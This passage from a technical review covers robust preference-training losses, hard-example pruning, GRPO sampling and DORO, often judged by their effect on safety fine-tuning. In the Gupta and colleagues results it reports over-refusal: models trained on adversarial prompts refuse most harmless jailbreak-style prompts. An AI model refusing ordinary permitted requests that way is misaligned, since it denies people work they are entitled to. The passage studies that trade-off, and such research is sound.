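Only the sigmoid loss stops learning from badly ranked pairs. At a margin of −5, a pair has 90% as much influence under conservative DPO as under DPO. Conservative DPO mainly limits confidence on easy pairs. Its slope changes sign at a margin of 2.2, so training pushes larger margins back down.

Robust DPO increases the influence of every pair, including the mislabelled ones. This works on average because correct labels outnumber reversed ones, but it needs more data. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that if a fraction ε of the labels is reversed, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO would with clean labels. This is 1.6 times as many when 10% of the labels are reversed, and 25 times as many at 40%. A rare kind of request with only five pairs could easily have too few for the errors to cancel.

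The sigmoid loss is the preference version of mean absolute error. For a pair with margin m, the model gives the label probability σ(m), and the loss is 1 − σ(m). The loss is also symmetric, because its values at m and −m add up to 1. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested it alongside a ramp loss, which has a slope of 0.5 between margins of −1 and 1 and zero everywhere else, so a pair with a margin below −1 has no influence on training.

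At the start of training, these losses down-weight rare examples less than DFT does. Every pair begins with a margin of 0, where the sigmoid loss is steepest, even if both answers are very improbable. A rare pair loses influence only if training on other pairs lowers its margin.

That could happen to the question about killing a Python process if most pairs whose prompts contain "kill" reward a refusal. As the margin of that question's correctly labelled pair fell, DPO would give the pair more influence, while the sigmoid loss would give it less.

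Some methods are harder to classify by name. ROPO's loss is a weighted mixture of the DPO and sigmoid losses, so a badly ranked pair still has some influence on training. Dr. DPO borrows from distributionally robust optimization, but it gives badly ranked pairs less weight, much as a negative tilt does.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) presents DPO-PRO, which estimates the share of people who would prefer each answer and penalizes a model for being confident when opinion is nearly even. If 90% prefer an answer and the method's robustness setting is 0.1, a pair with a margin of −5 has an influence of 0.99, about the same as in DPO. When each pair has only a yes-or-no label, DPO-PRO is identical to DPO.

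### Experiments with reversed preferences

Nishimori and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from each of two data sets, after reversing up to 40% of the labels at random. One was Anthropic HH, a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other was UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions. GPT-4o-mini then judged how often the model's response was more helpful than a reference response:

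| Loss | HH, none reversed | HH, 40% reversed | UltraFeedback, none reversed | UltraFeedback, 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Conservative DPO | 84.3% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 54.4% |
| Robust DPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Ramp loss | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

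The sigmoid loss beat DPO in every column, even where no labels had been deliberately reversed. Conservative and robust DPO performed about the same as DPO. ROPO normally also filters out suspect pairs, but this comparison used only its loss.

The judge rated only helpfulness, although half of the experiment used data that was partly about harmlessness. A model that had gotten worse at refusing some rare kind of harmful request could have scored just as well.

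Robust DPO did better in other experiments. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews, with 40% of the labels reversed. Its average reward was 0.99 with robust DPO, 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO.

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, had GPT-5.1 compare each method's responses with DPO's on 800 prompts. A score of 1 means that wins and losses were equal. On the HH dialogues, the scores were:

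| Method | 20% reversed | 30% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Robust DPO | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| Dr. DPO | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| Qu and colleagues' method | 1.45 | 1.61 | 1.24 |

Their own method trains a small network to set each pair's weight between 0 and 1. On a set of Reddit summaries with 20% of the labels reversed, the average weight was 0.72 for correct pairs and 0.33 for reversed ones. On the HH dialogues with 40% reversed, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the network barely distinguished the two groups and roughly halved the influence of both. The averages also don't show which correct pairs got the lowest weights, and some of those could be the rare valid ones.

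The evidence for DPO-PRO is weaker. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small Phi-3 model on UltraFeedback and used a reward model to compare its responses with the preferred ones in the data. With no noise, the best DPO-PRO setting won 32.6% of comparisons, against 29.8% for DPO. When they mixed in 30% reversed preferences, it won 27.8%, against 28.2% for DPO and 29.1% for Dr. DPO. The paper nevertheless describes DPO-PRO as ahead at every noise level.

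At 60% noise, DPO-PRO led DPO, 24.1% to 21.8%. But at that noise level, most of the training preferences are reversed, so a method can do better simply by learning less from them.

All of these results are averages over test prompts, so they don't separate rare prompts from common ones or one category of harm from another. The added errors were also random, which suits methods that ignore whatever doesn't fit the general pattern. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, such as when two answers are similar.

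### Minority preferences treated as noise

A label that doesn't fit the pattern isn't always a mistake. In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied preference training for image-generating diffusion models. They define "minority samples" to include both labelling errors and "valid but niche preferences", then reduce the influence of the whole group.

In one of the paper's examples, the training data contained two pictures of a girl who used to be a cat, with the right-hand picture labelled as better. Of 25 people asked, 18 preferred the left-hand picture and seven agreed with the label. Nothing in the paper suggests that the seven misunderstood the question.

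Their method, Adaptive-DPO, compares several versions of the model from different points in training. A pair gets a high minority score, u, if these versions tend to disagree with its label and their margins for it vary widely. For the smaller of two image models, the pair's weight was:

weight = 1 / (1 + 10u)

A score of 0.1 therefore halves a pair's weight. On the original data, the method raised the smaller model's average score on ImageReward, an automatic judge, to 0.43, compared with 0.16 for ordinary preference training. With 20% of the labels deliberately reversed, the scores were 0.34 and 0.00.

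Part of this improvement could come from removing mistakes and part from ignoring unusual tastes. The automatic judges can't separate the two, because they give each image one score for everyone. To find out whether the seven people lost anything, someone would have to ask people who share their taste.

The choice of loss involves a similar judgment, even without a minority score. Suppose the training data included all 25 votes on the cat picture, so that 72% of the labels favored one image, and the model could fit this pair freely. Each loss has its minimum at a different strength of preference:

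| Loss (ε = 0.1) | Preference for the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | 68% |
| DPO | 72% |
| Robust DPO | 78% |
| Sigmoid loss | 100% |

DPO reproduces the split in the votes. Robust DPO treats some of the disagreement as error and corrects for it. The sigmoid loss preserves which answer won but not the margin, the same sharpening that DFT causes in SFT.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest that disagreement matters less in text, where they consider criteria such as length or accuracy simpler. That seems wrong for judgments about harm, on which the speakers of African American Language in the study by Deas and colleagues barely agreed. When only one annotator in five recognizes the coded insult, DPO can retain a 20% preference for the response that avoids it. The sigmoid loss would train the model to prefer the response with the insult as strongly as if all five had chosen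 it.

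## Removing examples because they are hard

Hard-example pruning deletes examples that a robust loss would only down-weight. Some developers prune hard examples even when they believe them to be correct, because the model doesn't seem able to learn from them yet. Others delete easy examples to avoid using computation on what the model already does well. Both practices depend on a difficulty score, and the choice of score affects which rare examples stay in the training data.

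### How developers score difficulty

A developer gets a held-out loss by training a model on part of the data and measuring its loss on the rest. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for preference pairs in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. A pair has a high held-out loss when the patterns in the other pairs lead the model to favor the rejected answer.

Gao and colleagues also recorded each pair's "learned step", the training step after which its DPO margin stayed above 0.4. Four models learned 300 test pairs in much the same order across 40 training runs. Ranking pairs by learned step gave almost the same order as ranking them by held-out loss, with correlations of about 0.93. Held-out loss takes much less compute, because finding the learned step means checking every pair after every update.

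Prediction variance measures how much the model's probability for the correct label varies during training. Dynamic Uncertainty uses it to prune image datasets, as Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) explain in *DRoP*. The variance is low both for images the model always gets right and for images it never learns.

For a model that writes answers, a developer can sample many answers to the same prompt and count the failures. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, sampled 64 answers per prompt, so a prompt with 16 harmful answers had a failure rate of 25%. This method requires a reliable judge but no reference answer.

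Image researchers use several other scores. EL2N applies the error norm's formula to a whole image after brief training. GraNd is the size of an example's gradient. Forgetting counts how often the model learns an example and then gets it wrong again.

Methods also differ in which end of the ranking they delete:

| Method | Score | Examples deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Selective DPO | Held-out loss | The hardest |
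| EL2N, GraNd, Forgetting | As described above | The easiest |
| Dynamic Uncertainty | Prediction variance | Those with steady predictions, right or wrong |
| Self-Mined Hardness | Failure rate over 64 answers | Prompts that always or never fail, then the easier half of the rest |
| Dynamic sampling (in reinforcement learning) | Failure rate in a small group of answers | Prompts where every answer gets the same reward |

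### Selective DPO

Gao and colleagues proposed Selective DPO, which removes the hardest preference pairs in three steps:

1. Split the data randomly into halves and train a separate model on each half with DPO. Repeat with new splits until there are six of these reference models.
2. Score each pair with the three models that did not train on it, and average their losses.
3. Keep the half with the lowest losses and train the final model on it, from easiest to hardest.

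The training data came from UltraFeedback. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares the trained model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4-Turbo's answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. Arena-Hard is a similar test with harder prompts.

| Model | Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
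|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 12.5% | 15.1% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 15.5% | 18.2% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Selective DPO | 25.3% | 24.9% | 24.1% |

The paper's headline gain of 9–16% is in percentage points of win rate, not corrected for answer length. The length-controlled gains are smaller, at 12.0 and 6.7 points, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favors longer answers. Most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs, since shuffling the easy ones made little difference.

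Gao and colleagues concluded that label errors were not the main reason the hard pairs hurt performance. They tested this by reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller data set, and performance still declined when training reached those pairs.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Reversing every label in a group helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing them all would make 70% wrong. So the experiment rules out that most of the hard pairs were mislabelled, but many still could have been.

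Better evidence comes from a test that corrected only the labels a reward model disputed. The corrections raised the win rate from 12.5% to 13.1% for Mistral and from 15.5% to 15.9% for Llama, far less than Selective DPO did. Label errors that the reward model could detect therefore explain little of Selective DPO's gain.

Gao and colleagues also read some of the pairs. Around the 60th percentile of difficulty, where Mistral's performance began to decline, the labels were correct but the tasks were demanding, such as a sum with a 15-digit number or a translation from Japanese into Filipino. Among the hardest pairs, some labels looked wrong, including one that marked a rambling answer as better than a correct, concise one. Ranking by held-out loss had therefore put mislabeled pairs at the same end as correctly labeled pairs with unusual tasks.

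The best share of the data to keep rose with model size across three Qwen-2.5 models, from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 71% at 7 billion and 81% at 14 billion. Gao and colleagues interpret this to mean that larger models have the capacity to learn from harder pairs. If the trend continued, there would be little reason to drop hard pairs when training today's much larger models. But the trend comes from one family of models and one set of about 7,000 pairs.

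Pruning with Selective DPO lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for all four models tested. Mistral scored 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO, and the other three models lost between 0.8 and 6.1 points. The paper reports no safety benchmark, so its results don't show whether Selective DPO changes how models handle harmful requests.

Gao and colleagues say Mistral's score dropped because many of the deleted pairs involved mathematics and because the model often wrote correct answers in a conversational style that the automatic marking didn't accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6%, so a small change in the cut-off made a large difference to one subject.

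Mistral's win rate in conversation more than doubled while its mathematics score halved, which anyone looking only at the win rate would have missed. The pairs that were too hard for the model also included tasks in less common languages. Pruning a safety data set by held-out loss could therefore remove refusals in those languages, though nobody has shown that this happens.

### Pairs with similar answers

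A preference pair can also be hard because its two answers are almost equally good. DPO has a particular problem with such pairs. Its loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers, so the loss can fall even when both become less probable and some other answer becomes more probable.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never" as the reply to a single prompt. On average over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1% during training, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. Reducing the probability of "Never" also reduced that of "No" because the model represents the two words similarly.

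The same thing happened in safety training, where using DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. This could happen if, for example, both answers in a pair are refusals and one is slightly better. Training makes the worse refusal less likely, but the better one also becomes less likely, so compliance becomes more likely.

Razin and colleagues scored each pair by the similarity of the model's internal representations of the two answers. Deleting the most similar pairs kept the model from becoming less safe, and worked better than keeping them and adding an SFT term to the training loss. This is good evidence that removing one kind of difficult pair can make a model safer. However, the refusal rate is an average over many kinds of unsafe prompt, so it can rise even if the model refuses some kinds less often.

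In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping such pairs. They defined difficulty by the gap between a language model's ratings of the two answers. Their method, MixDPO, uses DPO on pairs with larger gaps, then SFT on the preferred answers from the 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs with a gap below 0.5. SFT avoids displacement because it directly raises the probability of the preferred answer.

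They compared methods on Llama-3-8B using a different judge from Gao and colleagues, so the figures are comparable only within this table:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.8% | 9.4% | 20.4% |
| Selective DPO | 30.4% | 8.9% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO | 36.7% | 14.4% | 16.6% |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2 but worst on Arena-Hard. A more direct comparison used the same DPO stage with or without SFT on the small-gap pairs afterward. Adding SFT raised the length-controlled win rate and had little effect on the uncorrected one, so these pairs did contain something useful.

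The benefit disappeared when too many pairs were moved to SFT. The win rate was 36.7% with about 10% of pairs moved, but fell to 25.5% with a quarter and 2.6% with half.

Selective DPO's gains also may not apply widely. In tests by Pang and colleagues, it won only 1.1% of comparisons when applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while DPO won 20.3%. On the smaller preference data set that Gao and colleagues had used, it won 5.2% when applied to Llama-3-8B, while DPO won 12.2%.

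MixDPO judges a pair's difficulty by the gap between its two answers' ratings, while Selective DPO uses held-out loss, so MixDPO doesn't refute the case for Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues found that the rating gap barely predicted held-out loss. A model can correctly rank two answers with similar ratings, or misrank two with very different ratings. A correct refusal in a rare language, paired with a harmful answer, would probably have a large rating gap, so MixDPO would train on the pair with DPO, while Selective DPO might delete it.

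### Pruning that removed whole classes

Image classification makes it easier to see how pruning affects the weakest groups, because every image has a class label. Vysogorets and colleagues compared several pruning methods class by class. With one common network on CIFAR-100 and another on ImageNet, Dynamic Uncertainty had arguably the best average accuracy of any method but extremely poor accuracy on the worst class.

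When Dynamic Uncertainty kept only 10% of CIFAR-100, some classes had no images left. It tended to remove the most images from the classes where an ordinary classifier already did worst. The variance score may be the reason, since the model's predictions are as steady for an image it never learns as for one it always gets right.

EL2N and GraNd, which keep the hardest images, treated classes more evenly than Dynamic Uncertainty did, but they improved performance on the worst class only slightly, if at all, compared with training on the full dataset.

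Vysogorets and colleagues proposed a simpler method, DRoP, which sets a quota for each class and then chooses images at random within it:

share of a class to keep = overall share to keep × error rate on that class / average error rate

The error rates come from a model trained on the full data and tested on separate images. Suppose a developer wants to keep half the data from two equally large classes with error rates of 10% and 30%. The average error rate is 20%, so DRoP keeps 25% of the easier class and 75% of the harder one. If a class's quota exceeds 100%, the method keeps the whole class and spreads the excess across the other classes.

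After DRoP removed half of CIFAR-100, accuracy on the worst class was 45.4%, up from 35.8% with all the data, but average accuracy fell by just under 6 points. So pruning can help the weakest class, though the tradeoff here was the reverse of the one with Dynamic Uncertainty. Like two-level tilting, DRoP needs class labels.

### An example with two classes

Vysogorets and colleagues use a small mathematical example to explain why quotas work. Two equally common classes differ in one measurement, which follows a normal distribution in each. In the easy class, it has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. In the hard class, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1. The classifier chooses a threshold t and assigns everything above it to the hard class. The error rates are:

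easy-class error = Φ((−1 − t) / 0.5)

hard-class error = Φ(t − 1)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The best threshold depends on the goal:

| Goal | Threshold | Easy-class error | Hard-class error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error | −0.17 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Lowest worst-class error | −0.33 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Moving the threshold to −0.33 cuts the hard-class error by 3 points and raises the average error by about 0.6. The worst-class error is lowest at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, because moving it in either direction would raise one of them.

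Ordinary training, which minimizes the average error, will settle on −0.33 if the developer makes the sizes of the two classes proportional to their standard deviations. The data then needs twice as many hard-class examples as easy-class ones. A developer who wants to halve the data can keep a random third of the easy class and a random two thirds of the hard class.

Deleting the most typical examples, those close to the mean of their class, does not have this effect. It removes more of the easy class, whose examples are closer together, and so changes the mix in the right direction. But it leaves all the examples near the boundary between the classes, and the threshold depends on those. Vysogorets and colleagues found that the threshold hardly moved, whereas deleting the same number from each class at random did improve the worst-class error.

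Deleting the hardest examples wouldn't help either. Suppose the developer trains once, gets a threshold of −0.17 and removes every misclassified example. A second round of training would produce the same threshold, with no errors on the remaining data. The classifier would still get 12.1% of the hard class wrong on new cases, but it would get a perfect score on a test set pruned the same way.

### Hard examples in safety training

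Two studies of safety training support keeping hard examples. In *DataRx* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, who also built the DataShield filter, looked for examples that would keep a model safe while it learned an ordinary task such as mathematics.

Researchers first divided harmful prompts into those a model already refused and those it answered harmfully. Every prompt had the same one-sentence refusal as its target, so target quality could not affect the result. Fine-tuning on the prompts the model had answered harmfully gave lower attack success rates on all three models tested.

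Their full method replaces this division with a graded score. The score is how strongly the model's internal activity indicates refusal for the reference answer, minus the same measure for the model's own answer. A high score means the example would teach the model a refusal it doesn't yet give.

The table shows attack success rates averaged over seven tasks and three safety benchmarks. The researchers added one safety example for every 100 task examples, from one of two collections:

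| Safety examples added | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails made the models much less safe than adding none. The collection includes bad answers, such as one that went along with a question about slipping an insect into someone's food. DataRx chooses only from refusals of harmful requests, so much of its advantage on BeaverTails probably comes from avoiding such answers.

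In a narrower test, Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of difficulty by ranking examples twice, first by the reference answer's score alone and then by that score minus the score of the model's own answer. On Aegis, the subtraction lowered Llama's attack success rate from 3.4% to 0.7% and Mistral's from 4.7% to 1.8%. Choosing refusals that the model doesn't already give therefore seems to help, although over-refusal generally rose as attack success fell.

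Gupta and colleagues measured that trade-off more fully. They took 5,000 adversarial prompts, sampled 64 answers to each from two Llama models, and had three judge models vote on whether each answer was harmful. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 2,607 prompts never drew a harmful answer, five always did, and 2,388 sometimes did.

They trained on half of that last group, either the hardest half or a random half. The target for each prompt was one of the model's own answers that the judges had rated safe. In some runs, they mixed in an equal number of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. The table gives attack success on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, and refusals of harmless prompts written in the same style:

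| Training | 8B: attack success | 8B: refusal of harmless prompts | 3B: attack success | 3B: refusal of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Without the harmless prompts, the models learned to refuse almost anything that looked like a jailbreak, and it hardly mattered which half they were trained on. With the harmless prompts, training on the hardest half led to fewer successful attacks but many more needless refusals. Any model that becomes more inclined to refuse will show this pattern, so the result doesn't prove that hard examples teach a model to recognize harm more accurately. Gupta and colleagues also describe the result as a trade-off.

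Gupta and colleagues' selection also removed some rare cases at both ends. The five prompts that always drew a harmful answer were the model's worst failures, but the model had produced no safe answers to them to use as targets. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a stronger model could write the missing answers.

Most prompts in the easier half had failure rates of 5% or less, so their harmful answers belong to the output tail. Even a prompt that produced no harmful answers may be unsafe, since a prompt with a 1% failure rate has a 53% chance of producing none in 64 attempts. The tests generated one answer per prompt, always choosing the most probable next token, so they could not show what happened to rare answers.

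These results conflict less with Selective DPO than they appear to. In Gupta and colleagues' study, every target was an answer the model could already produce and most of the judges had rated safe. Some of the hardest pairs in Selective DPO's data were mislabeled, and others involved tasks beyond the model's ability. A hard prompt with a reliable target is a much better training example than a pair that is hard for an unknown reason.

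### Groups of answers with identical rewards

Reinforcement learning can neglect hard prompts even if nobody removes them. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a safe answer earns 1 and a harmful one earns 0. In a group of 16 with one harmful answer, that answer has an advantage of −3.9 and each safe one has 0.26. But if all 16 answers are safe, or all 16 are harmful, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no training signal.

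Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the chance that a group contains both kinds of answer. For a failure rate f and a group of G answers, it is:

chance of a mixed group = 1 − f^G − (1 − f)^G

An alternative is to keep sampling answers to a prompt until both kinds appear. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that this takes an average of 1/(f(1 − f)) − 1 answers. The two formulas give:

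| Failure rate | Groups of 16 that are mixed | Average answers needed to get both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | more than 99.9% | 3 |
| 10% | 81% | 10 |
| 1% | 15% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 10,000 |

At a failure rate of 0.1%, only about one group in 63 contains a failure. The failure's large negative advantage only partly makes up for this. *Learning on the Job* (2025) shows that, for very large groups, the average size of the advantage peaks at a failure rate of 50%. By the same reasoning, the average at 0.1% is only about 6% of that peak.

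The formulas are symmetric, so a prompt that fails 99.9% of the time also gives mixed groups only 1.6% of the time. GRPO therefore gets little training signal from prompts that nearly always pass or nearly always fail. Sampling rarely produces a harmful answer to an ordinary prompt, or a safe answer to reinforce on a rare kind of prompt that nearly always succeeds as an attack.

Chen and colleagues saw the second problem in safety training. When they trained reasoning models on harmful prompts, every answer was unsafe in half of the eight-answer groups. On difficult prompts, the rate of unsafe answers stayed high while the answers became more varied.

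They attribute the variety to an entropy bonus, a common addition to GRPO that rewards the model for spreading probability over more answers. When every advantage is zero, only this bonus and the penalty for moving away from the starting model affect training. If the two have equal weight and the model can produce only two answers, both unsafe, with starting probabilities of 90% and 10%, training moves those probabilities toward 75% and 25%. A filter that recognizes only the more common answer would then miss close to 25% of the unsafe answers instead of 10%.

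Ordinary GRPO also had uneven results. On Qwen3-4B, it lowered the share of harmful answers from 38.2% to 32.6% on one benchmark and from 43.0% to 34.5% on another, but raised it from 8.3% to 32.0% on a third. The other three models improved on all three benchmarks, so the increase may be specific to Qwen3-4B. Uniform groups could have contributed to it, but the experiment doesn't test that.

To restore the missing signal, Chen and colleagues added a safe reference answer for each harmful prompt and trained the model to reproduce it, much as in SFT. Together with other changes, this reduced Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers to between 0% and 3.2% on the same benchmarks. The reference answer matters most when the model never produces a safe answer of its own.

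### Dynamic sampling

When all the answers in a prompt's group get the same reward, the model learns nothing from those rewards, so many developers now drop these groups. *DAPO* (2025) proposed dynamic sampling, which draws extra prompts, discards those whose answers were all right or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full. The paper reports that this reached the same performance with less training. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) explains that keeping these groups shrinks the batch's overall update and makes it more sensitive to noise.

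Dropping a uniform group does less damage than deleting an example from the data, because the group's advantages were already zero and the prompt can return later, when the model may give mixed answers. However, another prompt, usually one of medium difficulty, takes the group's place in the batch, so training concentrates on prompts the model gets right about half the time and the others have even less influence. If training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, dropping a group also removes that penalty on prompts the model currently handles safely.

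The case against dropping these groups also comes mainly from reasoning tasks. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that models did worse at points in training when a larger share of problems had only wrong answers (a correlation of −0.86). But a weaker model fails more problems, so one would expect this correlation even if uniform groups did no harm. *COPO* (2025) points out that small models get only wrong answers on most problems, so dynamic sampling wastes most of their data. It argues that models could still learn something from these problems through comparisons across the whole batch.

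Some methods skip prompts even earlier. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts each prompt's success rate before the model generates any answers, and keeps the prompts with intermediate predicted rates. This avoids generating answers that training would discard. But if the predictor has seen few prompts in a rare encoding, it could wrongly rate them as easy, and the model would never generate answers to them.

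The effect of dynamic sampling on rare safety failures is therefore still inferred from how the method works. Fixed filters carry a greater risk. Reflection AI dropped safety tasks that its model already handled reliably. If a model fails on a prompt 0.1% of the time, a check of 16 answers would find no failures 98.4% of the time. If a developer then removed that prompt permanently, later training could make the model less safe on it, and there would be no new answers to reveal the change.

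## Training objectives that protect rare cases, and what they cost

Training can also give more weight to the examples the model fits worst, which is the opposite of loss truncation. This helps with rare valid examples but also increases the influence of wrong ones, so the main difficulty is learning the rare examples without learning the mistakes.

### Training on the worst fraction

The simplest such method minimizes CVaR, the mean loss over the worst fraction α of examples, using an equivalent formula:

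CVaR = minimum over η of [ η + (1/α) × mean of max(loss − η, 0) ]

The best η is the loss that only a fraction α of examples exceed. With α = 10% and a batch of 100, ten examples determine the whole update, each with ten times its usual weight.

CVaR training is one form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes the mean loss under whichever allowed reweighting of the data makes that loss highest. The developer sets how far the weights may move from equal. In CVaR, no example can have more than 1/α times its usual weight. Another form, χ²-DRO, limits the squared changes in the weights, so an example's influence grows with how far its loss exceeds a cut-off.

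Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *DORO* that if the smallest group makes up a fraction α of the data, no group's mean loss can exceed the CVaR, which is the mean loss on the worst fraction α of examples. For example, if a kind of refusal makes up 2% of the data, its mean loss can't be higher than that of the worst 2% of examples. A model that fits those worst examples well must therefore also fit that kind of refusal, even if nobody has labelled it or thought of it. Two-level tilting and class quotas can't provide this guarantee.

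### Wrong labels in the worst fraction

In the earlier filtering example, CVaR training with α = 9.62% would use only the 9,620 examples above the loss cut-off, and 47% of those have wrong labels.

Zhai and colleagues saw this problem on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years. They measured accuracy on four overlapping groups: white people, people of other races, men and women. CVaR and χ²-DRO did worse than ordinary training even on the group with the lowest accuracy, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training.

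The team then trained a model in the ordinary way, removed the 200 records with the highest losses, and repeated this until 4,049 of the 5,049 training records remained. Both DRO methods became accurate and stable on the remaining data. After the team flipped 20% of the remaining labels, both got much worse again, while the results of ordinary training barely changed.

The flipped labels are good evidence that label errors harm DRO. The removal experiment is harder to interpret, because even the best models predicted only about 70% of outcomes correctly. Many of the removed records were probably accurate but described people whose outcomes were hard to predict. DRO may therefore waste training on any example the model can't fit, whether or not its label is wrong.

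### DORO

DORO combines loss truncation with DRO. In its CVaR version, it sorts each batch by loss, drops the highest fraction ε, and minimizes the CVaR of the rest:

DORO loss = minimum over η of [ η + (1/α) × mean over kept examples of max(loss − η, 0) ]

With a batch of 1,000, ε = 1% and α = 10%, it ignores the ten highest losses and learns from the next 99.

Zhai and colleagues also tested it on CivilComments, a large set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The table gives accuracy:

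| Method | COMPAS, average | COMPAS, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.3% | 68.8% | 92.0% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.5% | 68.2% | 89.1% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.4% | 69.1% | 90.5% | 68.0% |
| χ²-DRO | 67.9% | 67.3% | 90.1% | 65.6% |
| χ²-DRO with DORO | 69.6% | 69.2% | 90.1% | 67.2% |

On COMPAS, DORO reversed the damage from DRO but beat ordinary training by less than half a point. On CivilComments, its CVaR version scored 3.4 points higher than ordinary training on the worst group and 1.6 points lower on average. The worst-group gain is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for the two worst-group scores overlap.

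The trade-off was much larger on CelebA, where the task was to identify blond hair. Ordinary training had an average accuracy of 95.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 53.9%. With χ²-DRO, these were 83.9% and 67.8%. Adding DORO raised worst-group accuracy to 68.3% but lowered the average to 82.2%, although the paper says DORO improved both measures on every data set.

DORO also needed group labels, although its training objective doesn't use them. The team needed the labels to choose the final model by its worst-group accuracy on validation data. They tried several ways of choosing without labels and found none satisfactory. A developer worried about an unknown kind of harmful prompt would have no such labels.

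DORO's performance also depends on its settings. On CelebA, the smallest group is about 0.8% of the data, but DORO worked best with α near 25%. Worst-group accuracy peaked at ε = 0.5% and fell as DORO dropped more examples. If the rare valid examples have the highest losses, as in two classes of DermaMNIST, DORO drops them first.

### Limits of DORO's guarantee

Zhai and colleagues proved that the model with the lowest possible DORO loss has a CVaR close to the best achievable on clean data. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, restate the bound with explicit constants. In its simplest form, it is:

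excess CVaR ≤ 4σ√ε / α

Here σ is the root-mean-square loss on clean data. With ε = 1% and α = 10%, the bound is 4σ. But CVaR can never exceed σ/√α, which is about 3.2σ here, so the bound adds no information. Without stronger assumptions about the losses, it is informative only when ε is less than a sixteenth of α.

Li and colleagues' more basic objection is that the theorem is about the model that exactly minimizes the DORO loss, and the DORO paper doesn't prove that its algorithm finds that model or comes close. They give an example in which the algorithm goes wrong when estimating the mean of some data with squared distance as the loss. With α = 100%, DORO reduces to loss truncation.

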